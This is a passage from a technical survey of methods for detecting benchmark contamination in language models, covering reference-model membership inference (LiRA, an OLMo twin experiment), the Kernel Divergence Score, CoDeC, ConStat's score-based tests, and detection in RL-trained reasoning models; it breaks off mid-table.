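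In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used reference models that had not trained on general web data: SILO, trained on freely licensed text, and Phi-1.5 and two TinyStories models, trained on text generated by GPT models. Such models are less likely to have trained on the same leaked text as the suspect model, but they also resemble it less. Across 20 parts of the Pile, most of the detectors they tried, with or without a second model, did no better than guessing, and none worked on all of them.

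They also showed that earlier successes could have come from differences in date. Min-k% Prob reached an AUC of about 0.7 in a test that treated Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation set as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, although Pythia had trained on neither.

Maini and colleagues therefore tested whole datasets. They computed many detection scores for the suspect texts and for held-out texts from the same source, used half of each set to learn which scores distinguished the two sets, and ran a t-test on the other half. With 1,000 texts, p-values were below 0.1 for all the training sets and above 0.5 for comparisons between two unseen sets. The test can raise false alarms if the held-out texts come from a different distribution, as Zarzecki and colleagues found. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that a dataset's source may no longer be available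 to supply held-out texts.

### Training many reference models

These results may be near chance because the references were too unlike the suspect model, or because a single exposure during pretraining leaves too little trace to detect with any reference. Telling these explanations apart requires reference models trained in the same way as the suspect.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), uses many such models. The tester trains some with the item and some without it, records each model's loss on the item, and fits a normal distribution to each group. If ℓ is the suspect's loss, the score is

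N(ℓ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the normal density, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the losses in each group. Suppose models trained without an item have an average loss of 2.60 on it, models trained with it average 2.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect with a loss of 2.52 is then 3.3 times as likely under the "in" distribution as under the "out" distribution.

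The models trained without the item are samples from the ideal reference distribution. They also show how much clean models differ, which a single R cannot show. A loss 0.08 below the clean average is strong evidence of contamination if clean models vary by 0.01, but weak evidence if they vary by 0.10. An "offline" version needs less compute because it omits the models trained with the item. With only one reference model and the same variance assumed for every item, it ranks items exactly as the simple log-likelihood ratio does.

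Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had attempted before. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They trained each one on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million texts, so the same models could serve as references for every text in the pool.

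With 128 reference models and one pass through the training data, the AUC varied with the size of the suspect model, from 0.547 at 489 million parameters to 0.699 at 85 million. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated passes through the training data had a much larger effect, raising the AUC for one model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

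Good references therefore recover a signal, but it remains weak for text seen only once in training. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The classification of an individual text often changed with the random seed used in training.

All of those 713 texts were hard to extract from the model. Even for the easiest, a tester who prompted the model with the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of seeing the next 50. Methods such as CDD, which look for memorised text in a few dozen samples, would probably miss such exposures.

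*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) reduces the compute LiRA needs. It fine-tunes one reference model with LoRA and estimates a probability distribution over the added parameters, from which the tester can draw many reference models with little extra compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's precision falls well below the near-perfect levels reported earlier when developers limit overfitting and members are rare. It recommends using the scores to rank items rather than to identify a few as certain members.

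### A reference that differs only in the leaked texts

An experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a much clearer measure of how good the reference has to be. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's base training in the original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's own model, trained with the same seed but without the new documents, served as a comparison. This comes close to the coin-toss experiment that Zhang, Das and colleagues proposed in theory.

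The table shows the results for documents that the model saw once. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on one document from each pair, at a significance level of 5%.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (average log-probability alone) | 0.519 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
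| Official run with a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 13 |

A reference trained by the same recipe was nearly as good as the twin. An outsider would struggle to reproduce it, because it was trained on exactly the same data, which most developers do not publish. The earlier checkpoint is much easier to obtain. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends the equivalent for fine-tuned models, which is the base model before fine-tuning. An earlier checkpoint shares the suspect's architecture and early training, but the ratio then reflects everything the suspect learned afterwards, and it cannot reveal a leak from before the checkpoint.

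Even comparison with the twin identified only 3.8% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so poor references cannot fully explain the earlier failures. The main obstacle was that training on the new documents also changed the model's predictions for documents it had never seen, by uneven amounts. ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text, and unseen arXiv papers gained an average of 0.042 in log-probability per token relative to the twin. Training on a particular paper added only 0.023 more.

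This effect comes from the first bracket of the formula, and it matters for benchmarks. Training on thousands of school maths problems, but on none from GSM8K, could raise the ratio for GSM8K as a whole. Testing more items would not correct the error, so even with a good second model, the test needs matched, unseen questions. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly reported the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

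The type of text and the number of copies also made a large difference. The AUC was 0.962 for StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, and 0.718 for full arXiv papers. Benchmark questions are closer in length to the posts, though the experiment did not include any. For arXiv papers, the share identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. (About 100 pairs at each higher level make these rates imprecise.)

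Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning weakened the evidence of contamination but did not erase it. After both models went through the same official post-training process, 89% of the average effect remained, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. An outside tester would have to give the reference model the same further training to make this comparison.

Methods without a trained reference have improved little. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, matching members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two methods that reached it divides the loss by the size of the text after zlib compression, a crude measure of difficulty. On Banaei's pairs, which were also matched by difficulty, the same method scored 0.517, so part of its success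 in *OLMo-Detect* may come from remaining differences in difficulty between members and non-members.

*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) reports better detection than the simple ratio at low false-positive rates on Duan's benchmark. However, the comparison puts the ratio at a disadvantage because its reference was a small Pythia model after a single training step, which had learned almost nothing about which texts are hard to predict.

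### Comparing a model with an altered version of itself

A tester can also make the second model by fine-tuning the suspect on the benchmark. The Kernel Divergence Score, which Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, measures how much this fine-tuning changes the suspect. This reverses the usual approach, because the second model has certainly trained on the items. If the suspect had already learned them, further training should change it little.

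The method measures internal representations rather than outputs. It takes an embedding of each item, a list of numbers from the model's final layer, before and after fine-tuning. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of two items, their similarity is Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With Φ′ᵢⱼ for the similarity after fine-tuning, the score is

S = −(1/E) Σ |Φᵢⱼ ln(Φᵢⱼ / Φ′ᵢⱼ)|,

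where the sum runs over all pairs and E is the square root of the sum of the original similarities. A higher (less negative) score suggests more contamination. With γ = 1, a pair whose squared distance grows from 0.50 to 0.90 contributes 0.61 × 0.40 = 0.24 to the sum. A pair that moves only from 0.50 to 0.55 contributes 0.03.

Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in 21 proportions, from 0% to 100% seen, and measured the rank correlation between the score and the seen share. The correlation averaged 0.990 on three datasets divided mostly by date. It was 0.944 on six parts of the Pile, where seen and unseen texts came from the same source, so differences in date do not explain the result. A related method that compares perplexity, which is computed from the model's outputs, before and after fine-tuning averaged only 0.398 on the first three datasets, and its score moved in the wrong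 direction on one of them.

The score has no threshold for declaring a benchmark contaminated. Choi and colleagues propose it for ranking benchmarks, but their experiments varied the share of seen texts within one dataset at a time. Two clean benchmarks with different kinds of text might get different scores. Fine-tuning for four passes through the data instead of one also reduced the linear correlation between the score and the share of seen texts from 0.993 to 0.643. The method needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models.

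CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, rely on the same effect as Lau and colleagues' later test: added examples from a dataset tend to help with unfamiliar items but can disrupt what a model has memorised. The procedure measures outputs, in the form of token probabilities:

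1. Compute the average log-probability of an item's tokens on its own.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again, counting only the original item's tokens.
3. Repeat for every item. The score is the share of items whose log-probability fell.

If the added text lowers the log-probability of 850 items out of 1,000, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and those between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. Across 13 models with known training data, the score separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999.

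That figure probably overstates how well CoDeC detects leaked benchmarks. For models trained on the Pile, the training datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the unseen datasets included recent benchmarks, newly digitised books and a system log, so the two groups differ in much more than whether the models trained on them. A better-controlled experiment fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and CoDeC's scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

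But fine-tuning on MMLU questions also produced high scores for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore responds to familiarity with a kind of text, whether or not the test items leaked. The researchers acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

Scores can also be high for other reasons. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept predicting that the text would end and reasoning or chat would begin. Very diverse datasets can reach 60% without any leak, since seeing one item does little to help a model predict the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore advise testers to compare a model's score with those of several others on the same dataset, including at least one model too old to have trained on it.

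## The scores of many models as the reference

The scores of many models can also serve as the reference. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) predicts how well a model should do on a benchmark from its score on a similar benchmark and the scores of other models on both. It compares distributions of scores across models, whereas CDD and the log-likelihood ratio examine the answers or probabilities of individual models. ConStat needs only final scores, so a tester can apply it to any model whose answers can be graded.

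### Translating a score from one benchmark to the other

Raw scores on two benchmarks are not comparable if one is harder, and even rewording the questions can make them harder. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of the outputs that Dekoninck's team released, in which clean base models scored about 21 percentage points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag items than on the originals. A tester who compared raw scores would have suspected all of these models of contamination.

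ConStat corrects for difficulty with percentiles. Let F_ref(s) be the share of reference models that score at most s on the reference benchmark, and let F be the same function for the original benchmark. The mapping

H(s) = F⁻¹(F_ref(s))

takes a score on the reference benchmark to its percentile among the reference models, and then to the score at that percentile on the original. The excess is the model's actual score on the original minus this prediction. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the excess is 35 points.

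Five invented reference models give the same prediction:

| Reference model | Reference benchmark | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% |
| B | 35% | 26% |
| C | 50% | 22% |
| D | 70% | 48% |
| E | 80% | 60% |

ConStat sorts each column separately and pairs the scores by rank, which gives (20, 12), (35, 22), (50, 26), (70, 48) and (80, 60). A score of 60% is halfway between 50% and 70%, so a straight line between those two points predicts 37%.

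In practice, ConStat fits a smoothing spline, a flexible curve, to the pairs. If xₖ and yₖ are the k-th lowest scores on the two benchmarks, the spline minimises

Σ (yₖ − H(xₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx.

The first term penalises distance from the points and the second penalises bends in the curve. Cross-validation, which checks how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit, sets λ, the balance between the two terms. Dekoninck and colleagues also add an imaginary model that guesses at random, so that the curve extends to low scores.

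The tester then estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing the reference models and the questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the excess each time. The 95% lower bound is twice the mean of these values minus their 95th percentile. If the mean is 35 points and the 95th percentile is 43, the bound is 27 points. The p-value is the smallest significance level at which the bound still reaches a chosen minimum excess, usually zero.

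In simulations with clean models, ConStat gave reliable p-values, while versions without the sorting or the resampling of models gave misleading ones. But the simulated model under test always had the same ability on both benchmarks, even when the reference models did not. Real models have different strengths. In the table, B does 4 points better on the original than the sorted pairs predict and C does 4 points worse, yet the curve can pass through every sorted pair. The bootstrap measures uncertainty about the curve and the scores, but not how far clean models typically fall from the curve. With enough questions, ConStat can therefore report a difference in strengths as significant even when contamination didn't cause it.

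### Reworded, new and related questions

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination by how far the inflated performance carries over.

| Kind | Reference benchmark | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The original items, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | The model does worse when the wording changes |
| Sample-specific | About 1,000 new items written by GPT-4 Turbo from examples | The gain does not extend to new items of the same kind |
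| Benchmark-specific | An existing benchmark for the same ability, such as the science test SciQ for ARC-Challenge | The gain does not extend to other tests of that ability |

They consider syntax-specific contamination the worst kind and benchmark-specific contamination by far the mildest, because even small differences between benchmarks can affect a score.

The syntax-specific test can distinguish training on the test set from training on the benchmark's official training questions, but it would have missed training on a paraphrased test set. In Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis, the gap between original and paraphrased items, measured relative to a clean base model, was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set, −1.2 points for models trained only on the official training questions, and −9.1 points for models trained on a paraphrased test set.

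This test can miss much of a leak's effect, as in Singh's experiments. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 GSM8K items each. Compared with unleaked items, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. The comparison between the two therefore missed about 76% of the gain, although the 95% interval is wide, from 50% to 113%. On ARC-Challenge, a leak that raised one model's accuracy by 49 points left a gap of −2 points. Those paraphrases kept the answer options unchanged, so a memorised answer still worked.

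*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems that ask for a mathematical construction, followed ConStat's approach by comparing models' scores on the original problems with their scores on versions reworded by GPT-4o. Most models scored about the same on both. The largest deviation, 4.0 ± 3.6 points for o1-mini, was not significant after a correction for the 12 models tested. This suggests that the models did not depend on the exact wording, but they could still have learned the solutions.

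### Contamination by presence or by effect

Most researchers define contamination as the presence of test items or their variants in the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues define it by its effect, as artificially inflated performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. They call a model δ-contaminated if this inflation is greater than δ. Under this definition, a model that trained on every test item but gained nothing is not contaminated, while a model that never trained on any can be, for example because its developer kept whichever version scored best on the benchmark.

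They give several reasons for this change. People who use a benchmark want to know whether its scores predict performance elsewhere. Web-scale training data contain examples of almost every task, so it is hard to distinguish a leak from ordinary training data. Definitions based on whether benchmark items are present in the training data also don't cover cases where developers select models by benchmark score. And a developer can evade tests for memorised text by training on reworded items, but can evade ConStat only if the improvement carries over to the reference benchmark.

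Experiments on forgetting support the argument that the mere presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data reveals little about its score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into pretraining text and compared models' accuracy on them with accuracy on held-back questions. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when training used twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the recommended amount. In OLMo 7B, four copies inserted partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, and 87% of this gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

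Forgetting isn't always complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found considerable forgetting, but 144 copies still had a significant effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes such differences to a model's capacity to memorise, which grows with its number of parameters, and to its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test set reduces the training loss. The effects of leaks in fine-tuning may also last longer, because less training follows.

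*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) combines the two definitions. It measures overlap between test items and training text in several ways, and judges each measure by its estimated performance gain, which is the difference between a model's score on the whole benchmark and its score on the part classed as clean. Meta used this approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It classed 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score. On HellaSwag, both the overlap and the estimated gain were high. The approach shows both whether contamination is present and how much it affects the score, but it requires access to the training data.

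The main objection to defining contamination by its effect is that this definition doesn't distinguish leakage from narrow skill. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each task, the difference disappeared. They conclude that the newer models scored higher mostly because they had more practice with the type of task, which the researchers consider legitimate.

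The format of a test can affect scores as much as its content. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, in which a model scores each answer as a continuation of the text. They did have an advantage when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. ConStat could therefore find an excess without a leak if a model has had less practice with the reference benchmark's format. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that answer format caused the Phi models' very large excess on GSM8K relative to MathQA.

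A reference benchmark in the same style avoids this problem but can hide part of a real leak. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, the held-back half of MuSR gained as much as the leaked half. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on ZebraLogic by 11.5 points on the leaked half and 6.5 on the held-back half, and on the programming benchmark MBPP by 17 and 9 points. A comparison with new items of the same kind would therefore show only 5 points of the gain on ZebraLogic, 8 on MBPP and none on MuSR. Other benchmarks in the same field mostly did not improve, so a test for gains specific to one benchmark would capture more of the effect, but it would also count gains from legitimate practice.

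Definitions based on presence can be equally broad. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes "domain-level contamination", in which the training data come from approximately the same distribution as the test set, as with two random halves of one benchmark. By that standard, training on GSM8K's official training questions would contaminate the GSM8K test.

Which definition is more useful depends on the question. ConStat's excess directly addresses whether a model's score overstates its ability, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know. Establishing whether a developer trained on the test set requires evidence that rules out practice, selection and unusual strengths as explanations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes ConStat's evidence as statistical rather than causal and notes that the method requires a defensible reference.

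### Tests on deliberately contaminated models

To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Instruct 7B and Phi-2 on half of GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag or a selection of MMLU subjects. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the wording of the leaked items and the other training text. They trained 70 models and excluded nine whose training had ended in a sudden rise in loss, which left 61. The 46 trained on the original items should show both syntax-specific and sample-specific contamination, while the 15 trained on reworded items should show only the sample-specific kind.

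| Method | Syntax-specific cases detected | Sample-specific cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| ConStat | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| Best competing method, with thresholds tuned on clean items | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Only competing method that needed no tuning | 21.7% | 16.4% |

For sample-specific contamination, ConStat missed one model and the best competitor missed 18, even though that competitor's thresholds had been set with clean items that a real tester would not have. For syntax-specific contamination, ConStat's lead was two models out of 46.

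Every model in this test was contaminated, so the detection rates give little information about false alarms. The only real negative cases were the models trained on reworded items, which should pass the syntax-specific test. All four such models for GSM8K passed it.

The team also checked ConStat's estimates against the gap between each model's scores on the leaked and held-back halves. Across the models, the estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in this gap (r² = 0.94). The table gives five of the 18 results for GSM8K. All values except the scores are in percentage points.

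| Model and leak | Score | Measured gap | Syntax-specific estimate | Sample-specific estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, five epochs on original items | 92.1% | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, five epochs on reworded items | 64.6% | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, one epoch mixed with other data | 69.8% | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Phi-2, one epoch mixed with other data | 59.8% | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
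| Phi-2, five epochs at a low learning rate | 60.1% | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The last row is the one sample-specific case that ConStat missed. The row above it shows why a tester needs more than a model's score history. Phi-2's score barely rose from the 58.9% it had before the fine-tuning, although it did 12 points better on leaked items than on held-back ones. The fine-tuning had probably weakened its general performance, and the memorised answers offset the loss.

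The sample-specific estimate was higher than the measured gap in 17 of the 18 GSM8K results, and the average difference across all 18 was 3.6 points. This may be because the held-back items resemble the leaked ones more closely than GPT-4 Turbo's new questions do. Training on the leaked half would then also help with the held-back half, and the measured gap would leave out this shared gain. Alternatively, ConStat may tend to overestimate. Several of its findings on public models are not much larger than 3.6 points.

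### The 2024 findings

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested dozens of public models. These are their main findings of sample-specific contamination in the Mistral, Llama and Yi families:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.5% | 3.1 |
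| Llama 2 Instruct 70B | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.6 |
| Yi-34B | ARC-Challenge | 64.0% | 5.0 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2% | 6.5 |

The three leading 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, each had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain these excesses, because the leaderboard included thousands of models and developers often chose settings by benchmark score.

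Other evidence supports some of these findings. Meta's own analysis found contamination on HellaSwag, and the Mistral family also did worse on the human-written GSM1k problems. All these models are now far behind the leading ones, so the results matter mainly as a test of the method.

The full results show that the type of model affects the estimate. They include four Llama models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Across the four benchmarks, the base model had the higher sample-specific estimate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the average difference over all 16 was 3.4 points. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the estimate was 7.6 points for Llama 3 70B and −1.9 for its instruction-tuned version. The tuned version starts from the base model's weights, so any leak in pretraining affected both. Tuning may have erased some memorised answers, but it may also have made the models better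 at questions written by another chatbot. That improvement would make base models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi-34B, look contaminated by comparison.

Dekoninck and colleagues consider sample-specific results unreliable for the model that wrote the synthetic questions, because those questions are probably easier for it. Models trained on GPT-written text, such as Phi-1.5, may have the same advantage. Phi-3-mini, a later model in that family, had estimates of −7.7 points on ARC-Challenge and −6.9 on HellaSwag, so it did much better on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than its scores on the originals would predict. Neither Phi-2 nor Phi-3-mini had a sample-specific excess on GSM8K, although nearly all Phi models did worse on GSM1k. An advantage on synthetic questions could therefore have hidden a gap that GSM1k's human-written questions revealed.

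A model that mishandles the test format can also produce a misleading result. Qwen 1.5 4B scored 6.5% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen 1.5 1.8B scored 31.2%, so the 4B model probably mishandled the format. ConStat still estimated its sample-specific excess at 5.4 points, with a p-value below 0.0001.

*Silencer* (2025), which studies how models favour themselves when they write benchmarks, used ConStat to test whether leaked questions could explain why some models unexpectedly did relatively better on human-written benchmarks than on most model-written ones. ConStat found significant contamination for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in mathematics, and for those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding. *Silencer* takes this as support for the leakage explanation. But the model-written benchmarks served as the reference, so ConStat mostly measured the same pattern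 again. A difference in how well the models handle model-written questions would produce the same result.

### Contaminated reference models

ConStat measures contamination only relative to the reference models. If a leak raised every model's score equally, no model would have an excess. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this limitation because relative scores are enough for choosing between models.

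They also argue that contaminated reference models only make the test less likely to flag a model. This is true if the original benchmark has leaked. Suppose the leak raised D's and E's original-benchmark scores in the invented table by 15 points each. The prediction for a model with 60% on the reference benchmark would rise from 37% to 44.5%, and the excess would fall from 35 points to 27.5. But if D and E had trained on the reference benchmark and gained 10 points there, the prediction would fall to about 33% and the excess would rise to about 39 points. This could happen in benchmark-specific tests, because their reference benchmarks are public too.

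As a check, Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their 20 reference models against the others. The findings for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 Instruct 70B come from this leave-one-out test. They then excluded Mistral 7B but kept the two Llama models, to avoid raising the rate of false alarms.

The check works only if most of the other models are clean. Fourteen of the 20 reference models belonged to the Llama or Mistral families. Models in one family often share training data, so a leak could affect several of them, and each would then look normal next to the others. The bootstrap also treats the models as independent examples. Braun describes the same problem, "the assumption under audit, applied one level up", in a method that uses a panel of presumably clean models.

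This is a practical problem with recent base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for leaked benchmark examples in four of them and recalculated their scores with no credit for those examples.

| Base model | Average score | Score without credit for leaked examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

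The model with the highest original average had the lowest adjusted average. On HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from 100% to 3.7%. The adjustment is strict, since a model might have solved some of the leaked examples without having seen them. Even so, a tester who used these four models as the reference would expect too high a score from strong models and could miss a leak in another model.

*DualEval* (2026) measured how much contamination among the reference models harms a related method. The method uses the results of many models to predict how each should do on each item, then looks for unexpected successes. Its developers simulated leaks by changing some results so that weak models succeeded on hard items. Detection worked best when the predictions came from clean data. It was worse, but still better than guessing, when the developers refitted the predictions to the contaminated results.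 The simulated leaks were a favourable case for detection, because a strong model's success on a leaked item would be less surprising.

Another solution is to use people as the reference population. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, and used the percentiles of human contestants to correct for changes in difficulty. For example, if contestants at a given percentile scored 60% in 2025 and 67% in 2024, a model that scores 60% on the 2025 contest should score about 67% on the 2024 contest.

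Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences on HMMT were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the AIME results to contamination and think that HMMT leaked less because it is less well known.

This reference population cannot have trained on a leaked web corpus, but the method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so an excess of 10 points amounts to three problems. A few problems that happen to suit language models could raise many models' scores by that much, but they could hardly explain an excess of 40 points, or 12 problems. The researchers also found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems online. They think this had little effect on the overall results because most of the eight were easy,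 but any help it gave models on the 2025 contest would make the excess for 2024 look smaller.

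## Models trained by reinforcement learning

Many of the detectors described so far work because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of the training text. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer supplies a question and a way to check the final answer, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A benchmark question can therefore leak at this stage without the model being trained on an official solution.

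In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer receives a reward r, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

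Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training on the same leaked problems. They mixed 64 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, into the training data of Qwen2-7B and held back 64 others. The table shows how well the model's loss on the official solutions separated the two groups.

| Training | AUC of loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
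| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 |

After two passes of RLVR, the model's loss had risen by 0.56 on the leaked problems and by nearly the same amount on the held-back ones. There was a weak sign of the leak in the model's accuracy instead, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on leaked problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on held-back ones. The fall widened the accuracy gap more than the rise did, and the 95% interval for the final gap is 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

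### Narrower answers without a leak

Probabilities of official solutions reveal little, and checking the model's own answers instead, as CDD does, can be misleading because reinforcement learning makes answers less varied on unseen problems too. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems at points while training Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The answers became more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

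The team also counted "rigid" sequences, meaning runs of three words or symbols that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem. These are the counts for sequences that expressed algebra or other logical steps:

| Training steps | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Unseen problems | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

The count rose more for training problems, but it also quadrupled for unseen problems. By step 200, the count for unseen problems was well above the count for training problems at step 100. A threshold that detected leaked problems in a lightly trained model would therefore flag many clean ones in a heavily trained model, and an outside tester rarely knows how long the model was trained.

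Token entropy has the same weakness. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that after reinforcement learning, most tokens can have an entropy near zero on leaked and clean problems alike. Low entropy is then no longer a sign of leakage by itself, because ordinary training explains it just as well. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that later reinforcement learning can also weaken the signal left by earlier leakage while the score stays inflated.

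Some reasoning models are trained by distillation, or fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. Token probabilities are still informative for these models. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) observes that questions used for distillation tend to elicit tokens with probabilities near 1, while other questions elicit more improbable ones. But if the model has also gone through reinforcement learning, probabilities near 1 would be weaker evidence that a question was used for distillation.

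### Asking the model for a different solution

Tao and colleagues designed their detector, Self-Critique, around a narrower hypothesis. A model rewarded for solving a particular problem should find it hard to leave the solution path it settled on, whereas on an unseen problem it should be able to change course. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding. The tester records the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, which gives a sequence E₁ of length L₁.
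2. The tester shows the model the question and its first answer, and asks for a different line of reasoning or an alternative solution. The model again decodes greedily, which gives E₂ with length L₂.
3. The tester adds zeros to the end of the shorter sequence and calculates

S = [E₁·E₂ / (‖E₁‖ ‖E₂‖)] × [min(L₁, L₂) / max(L₁, L₂)].

The first factor is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sequences rise and fall in the same proportions at the same positions. The second reduces the score if the answers differ in length. A high score counts as evidence of leakage.

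In this invented example, the first answer has six tokens with entropies 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, so the model could have produced a different token at only two points.

| Second answer | Entropies | Cosine | Length ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
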